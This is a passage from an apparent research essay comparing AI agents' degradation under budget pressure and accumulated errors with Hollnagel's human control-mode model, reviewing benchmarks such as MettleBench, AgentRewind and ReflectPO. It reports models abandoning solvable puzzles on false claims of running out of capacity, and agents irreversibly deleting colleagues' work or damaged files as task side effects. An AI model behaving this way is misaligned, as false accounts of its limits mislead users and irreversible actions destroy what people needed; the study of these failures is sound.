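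Some models reason less when told to hurry. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers interrupted models partway through their reasoning and told them to speed up. Qwen and GPT-OSS models wrote shorter reasoning, while Magistral barely changed. On easy tasks, accuracy stayed about the same despite the shorter reasoning.

Thinking less does more harm when the task is hard. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), agents played games that continued while they were thinking. One agent had a cap on its reasoning so it would always answer in time, and it made more logic errors as the cap got tighter. Another agent, which had learned through training how much to think, won 45 percent more often under the highest time pressure. Hollnagel's loop requires this trade-off between speed and success. But the first agent thought less because the researchers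 capped its reasoning, not because of anything it believed about time.

The closest match to felt time is "context anxiety", in which a model wrongly predicts that it will run out of tokens. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The longest versions take 4,095 moves, which was within the models' limits, but some models gave up, writing that the solution would exceed their capacity. Giving up in this way accounted for 73 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

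Runs in which a model expressed this worry were 15.3 percentage points less accurate than the same model's other runs on equally large puzzles. The models overestimated their token use by 24 percent in the worried runs and underestimated it by 19 percent in the others. These results resemble Hollnagel's account, with a false belief about resources leading to worse performance, but the researchers only observed the worry and didn't cause it. A run that is already going badly may produce both the worry and the wrong answer. When worried models did succeed, their answers were also 54 percent longer, so they don't seem to have been hurrying.

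Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a smaller model on correct solutions that expressed no worry. On five-disk puzzles, the share of answers expressing worry fell from 28 to 12 percent, and accuracy rose slightly, from 77 to 83 percent. The worry seems to be partly a habit that training can remove.

Newer models differ in how they respond to a real shortage of context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) warned four models when their context was nearly full and gave them a tool for replacing old parts of the record with a summary. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly stopped working and gave an answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised and carried on. Opus's response looks a little like opportunistic control, in which a hurried person takes the first acceptable option.

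The models that summarised recovered a resource they had already used, which no operator can do. With only 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56 percent of document research questions correctly when it managed its own record, compared with 21 percent when the surrounding program managed it automatically.

Some models also summarised long before they needed to. Without an instruction to wait, Kimi first did so after using 29 percent of a 128,000-token budget. With budgets of that size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summaries. Summarising early might reflect a false sense of shortage, or equally a habit from training, because Kimi's developers penalised it for overly long runs.

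### Several goals at once

An agent with more goals has more to do within the same budget, as a person does, and may fail more often for this reason alone. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test called MettleBench from 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements (7.8 on average). GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 62.2 percent of its runs. An agent that met each requirement 94 percent of the time, independently of the others, would do about as well (0.94^7.8 = 0.62). The 62.2 percent success rate therefore doesn't show that extra goals made the agent worse at any one of them.

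The requirements can also conflict. In one assignment, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a software project's history and recover colleagues' lost work. The lost work survives only as fragments that no branch of the project points to, and a thorough clean-up deletes such fragments, so an agent that cleans up first destroys the work permanently. Hollnagel might call this opportunistic, since the agent pursues one goal and ignores the side effects. But an agent with unlimited time could do the same if it didn't know how the clean-up tool works.

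MettleBench's feedback narrows what the agent attends to, because after each rejected submission it identifies only the first requirement the agent has failed to meet. If the agent then works on that requirement and neglects the rest, the cause may be the feedback rather than a loss of control.

To measure the effect of the number of goals, researchers would need to give an agent the same repair alone and alongside five others, and score only that repair. They would also have to allow enough extra calls for the other five, or they would be testing the effect of a shortage of calls. If the agent still did worse at the shared repair, the number of goals would matter in its own right. MettleBench wasn't designed for this comparison.

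### Detecting errors and reading results

Hollnagel's loop also depends on how well people judge whether their last action worked. Agents are often poor at this. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a stronger model mark the errors in runs by Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two sets of tool-using tasks. About 84 percent of the runs contained an error. The agent later corrected only 18.7 percent of its wrong steps, and it corrected every wrong step in only 14 percent of the runs that contained errors. Li and Cai also cite research showing that agents are worse at detecting their own errors than errors from outside sources.

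In people, crude evaluation is supposed to be a sign of low control. But an agent that checks its work badly from the first step was never in a higher mode, so its poor checking doesn't show a drop in control. Weak checking also limits the time loop, since an agent has no reason to hurry after a failure it doesn't notice.

Errors can be easy to detect when the evidence is already in the record. In one of Li and Cai's examples, a user wanted a spending limit worth 20,000 yuan. The agent converted this to 2,857.14 dollars but set the limit to 20,000 dollars. In its next reasoning step, it noticed that it had used the wrong currency and corrected the limit.

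Slow feedback affects agents and people differently. The surrounding program often pauses the agent until a tool returns its result, so the agent doesn't act in the meantime, as an impatient operator might. But if the tool returns "done" before the effect has appeared, the agent can repeat an action that was already working, as the gas operator did with the regulator. Agents are also bad at judging whether information is out of date. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe an earlier test, TicToc, in which agents kept failing to do so even when they had timestamps.

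A misleading result can do lasting damage. In one MettleBench run, an agent had to list a set of image files and leave six deliberately damaged ones unchanged. It ran the listing program with the wrong setting, and the program automatically replaced the six with valid images. The agent later made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals, and it finished with nine of ten requirements met. More time wouldn't have helped because the originals were gone.

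### What recovery methods reveal about the cause

AgentRewind, which Zhuang and colleagues published in August 2026, saves a copy of the agent's record and files at every step. When an agent decides it is stuck, it can choose an earlier point, and the program restores the record and files from that point and adds the agent's note about what went wrong. On MettleBench, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2 to 87.8 percent. The rate was 78.0 percent when the agent instead restarted from the beginning with notes on earlier failures.

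Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued two copies of each. Both copies got the same advice to try something different, but only one could rewind. The copies that could rewind succeeded 15 times, and the others 4 times. Task difficulty can't explain this gap, because both copies started from the same failed state.

The agents had no limit on time, steps or total tokens. A run stopped only when it succeeded or when the same requirement failed five times in a row. Without rewinding, GPT-5.4 still failed more than a third of the assignments. Agents can evidently get stuck even without a time limit, although people can too.

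To find out why rewinding worked, the researchers removed one part of it at a time:

| What the agent gets back | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Earlier files and record, plus a note | 87.8% |
| Earlier files and a note, but the failed attempt stays in the record | 65.9% |
| Earlier files and record, but no note | 51.2% |
| Earlier record and a note, but the files stay as they were | 43.9% |
| Nothing (the agent carries on) | 62.2% |

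Leaving the failed attempt in the record lowered success by 22 points, even though the files had been restored. Self-conditioning would produce such a drop, but the record also described file changes that the program had since undone, which could confuse any agent. The opposite mismatch, with an earlier record and later files, was worse than not rewinding at all. Some of the 22 points may therefore come from the mismatch rather than from the errors in the text.

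Agents with clean files, no trace of their errors and no note did worse than agents that carried on, probably because they repeated the mistakes they could no longer read about. Removing the text of a failure seems to help only if the agent keeps what it learned from it.

If an agent returned to its normal accuracy after researchers removed its errors from the text but gave it no extra time, lost time couldn't have been causing the extra errors. Hollnagel's loop would then be the wrong explanation for that agent, even if its failures clustered exactly as a hurried operator's do. The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues comes close to showing this for models that don't reason first, since the task had no deadline. AgentRewind can't show it, because the researchers didn't hold the number of extra steps constant, and deleting part of the record also frees context space, which is also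 a limited resource.

ReflectPO, from October 2026, leaves the errors in the text and trains the model to deal with them. During training, the software looks for a point where one attempt at a task did worse than another or began to loop. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent continues from there. Training rewards the new attempt according to how much it improves on the old one. The researchers delete the hint before updating the model, so it learns to recover without one.

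This raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 41.3, and a better way of working out which actions deserved the reward raised it to 43.2, so practice at recovery added only about 2 of the 6 points. The agent corrected 2.5 percentage points more of its wrong steps than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. Recovery is therefore partly a skill that an agent can learn without more time or a cleaner record. This is weak evidence about the cause of the decline, because a better-trained operator would also recover more often under Hollnagel's account.

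### Three positions on the parallel

One position is that control degrades in agents by the same mechanism as in people. Agents have real budgets, failures use them up, and an agent with less room to reason makes more errors. Context anxiety suggests that a false belief about resources may matter too. But agents often don't notice their budgets, and an agent can't cut its planning in response to a shortage it hasn't noticed. Agents often do better when researchers show them the budget.

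Another position is that agents show the same outward pattern as people for a different reason, which is that an early error stays in the text, the files or the agent's beliefs and leads to later ones. This fits the evidence from the altered histories, the agents that got stuck with no time limit, and the copies that recovered after rewinding. This position has the best support at present, but the cleanest evidence comes from simple tasks and older models that didn't reason first.

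A sceptic could also argue that comparing agents with people isn't useful. Agents can recover context they have used, return to an earlier state and read an exact log of what they did. Two models can respond to the same warning in opposite ways, and calling one of them "opportunistic" may add nothing to a description of its behaviour. But Hollnagel's distinction between real and believed time helps explain why a simple counter improved results so much. The comparison can be useful for designing displays even if it is wrong about causes.

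### A two-by-two test

Researchers could separate these positions by varying earlier errors and the remaining budget independently. They would make four copies of a programming agent that is about to start a new repair, all with identical, correct files. In two copies, the record would contain three earlier mistakes and their repairs. In the other two, it would contain only successful work, padded with harmless text to the same length. In each pair, one copy would have 40 tool calls left and the other 12, with the number displayed.

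A careful repair should take about ten calls, so that even the agents limited to 12 can do the job properly. If they skip the tests anyway, it won't be because the budget was too small. The researchers would record how many files each agent reads before editing, whether it runs the tests and whether the repair works.

| Earlier errors in the record | Calls left | Care if the mechanism is the same | Care if errors in the text are the cause | Care if there is no useful likeness |
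|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 40 | Normal | Normal | No consistent pattern |
| No | 12 | Lower | Normal | No consistent pattern |
| Yes | 40 | Normal | Lower | No consistent pattern |
| Yes | 12 | Lower | Lower | No consistent pattern |

"No consistent pattern" means that neither errors nor budget has the same effect across several models. If both matter, agents have two separate problems, and the table would show the size of each.

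If agents work less carefully after errors with 40 calls left, the cause would still be in some doubt, because Hollnagel treated the outcome of the last action as an influence in its own right. An extra group could help if its record replaced the text of the three mistakes with one sentence saying that they happened. That sentence should do about as much harm as the full text if knowing about a failure lowers control, but much less if the agent is continuing a pattern in the text. The success of AgentRewind's notes suggests that it would do less.

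Detecting a fall in successful repairs from 90 to 80 percent would take about 200 runs in each of the four groups, or 800 in total. This is feasible, since Ofengenden and Andriushchenko made 3,442 attempts in a single experiment. The agents also can't grow suspicious from one run to the next, as operators in a simulator might.

If a small budget does make agents less careful, researchers could then test the whole loop by counting failed tool calls towards the limit for half of the agents but not for the rest, as in *Spend Less, Reason Better*. The agents whose failures don't count would start with a slightly smaller budget, so that both groups had the same number of calls to use on average. If failures cluster more among the agents whose failures count, lost budget is causing some of the later failures.
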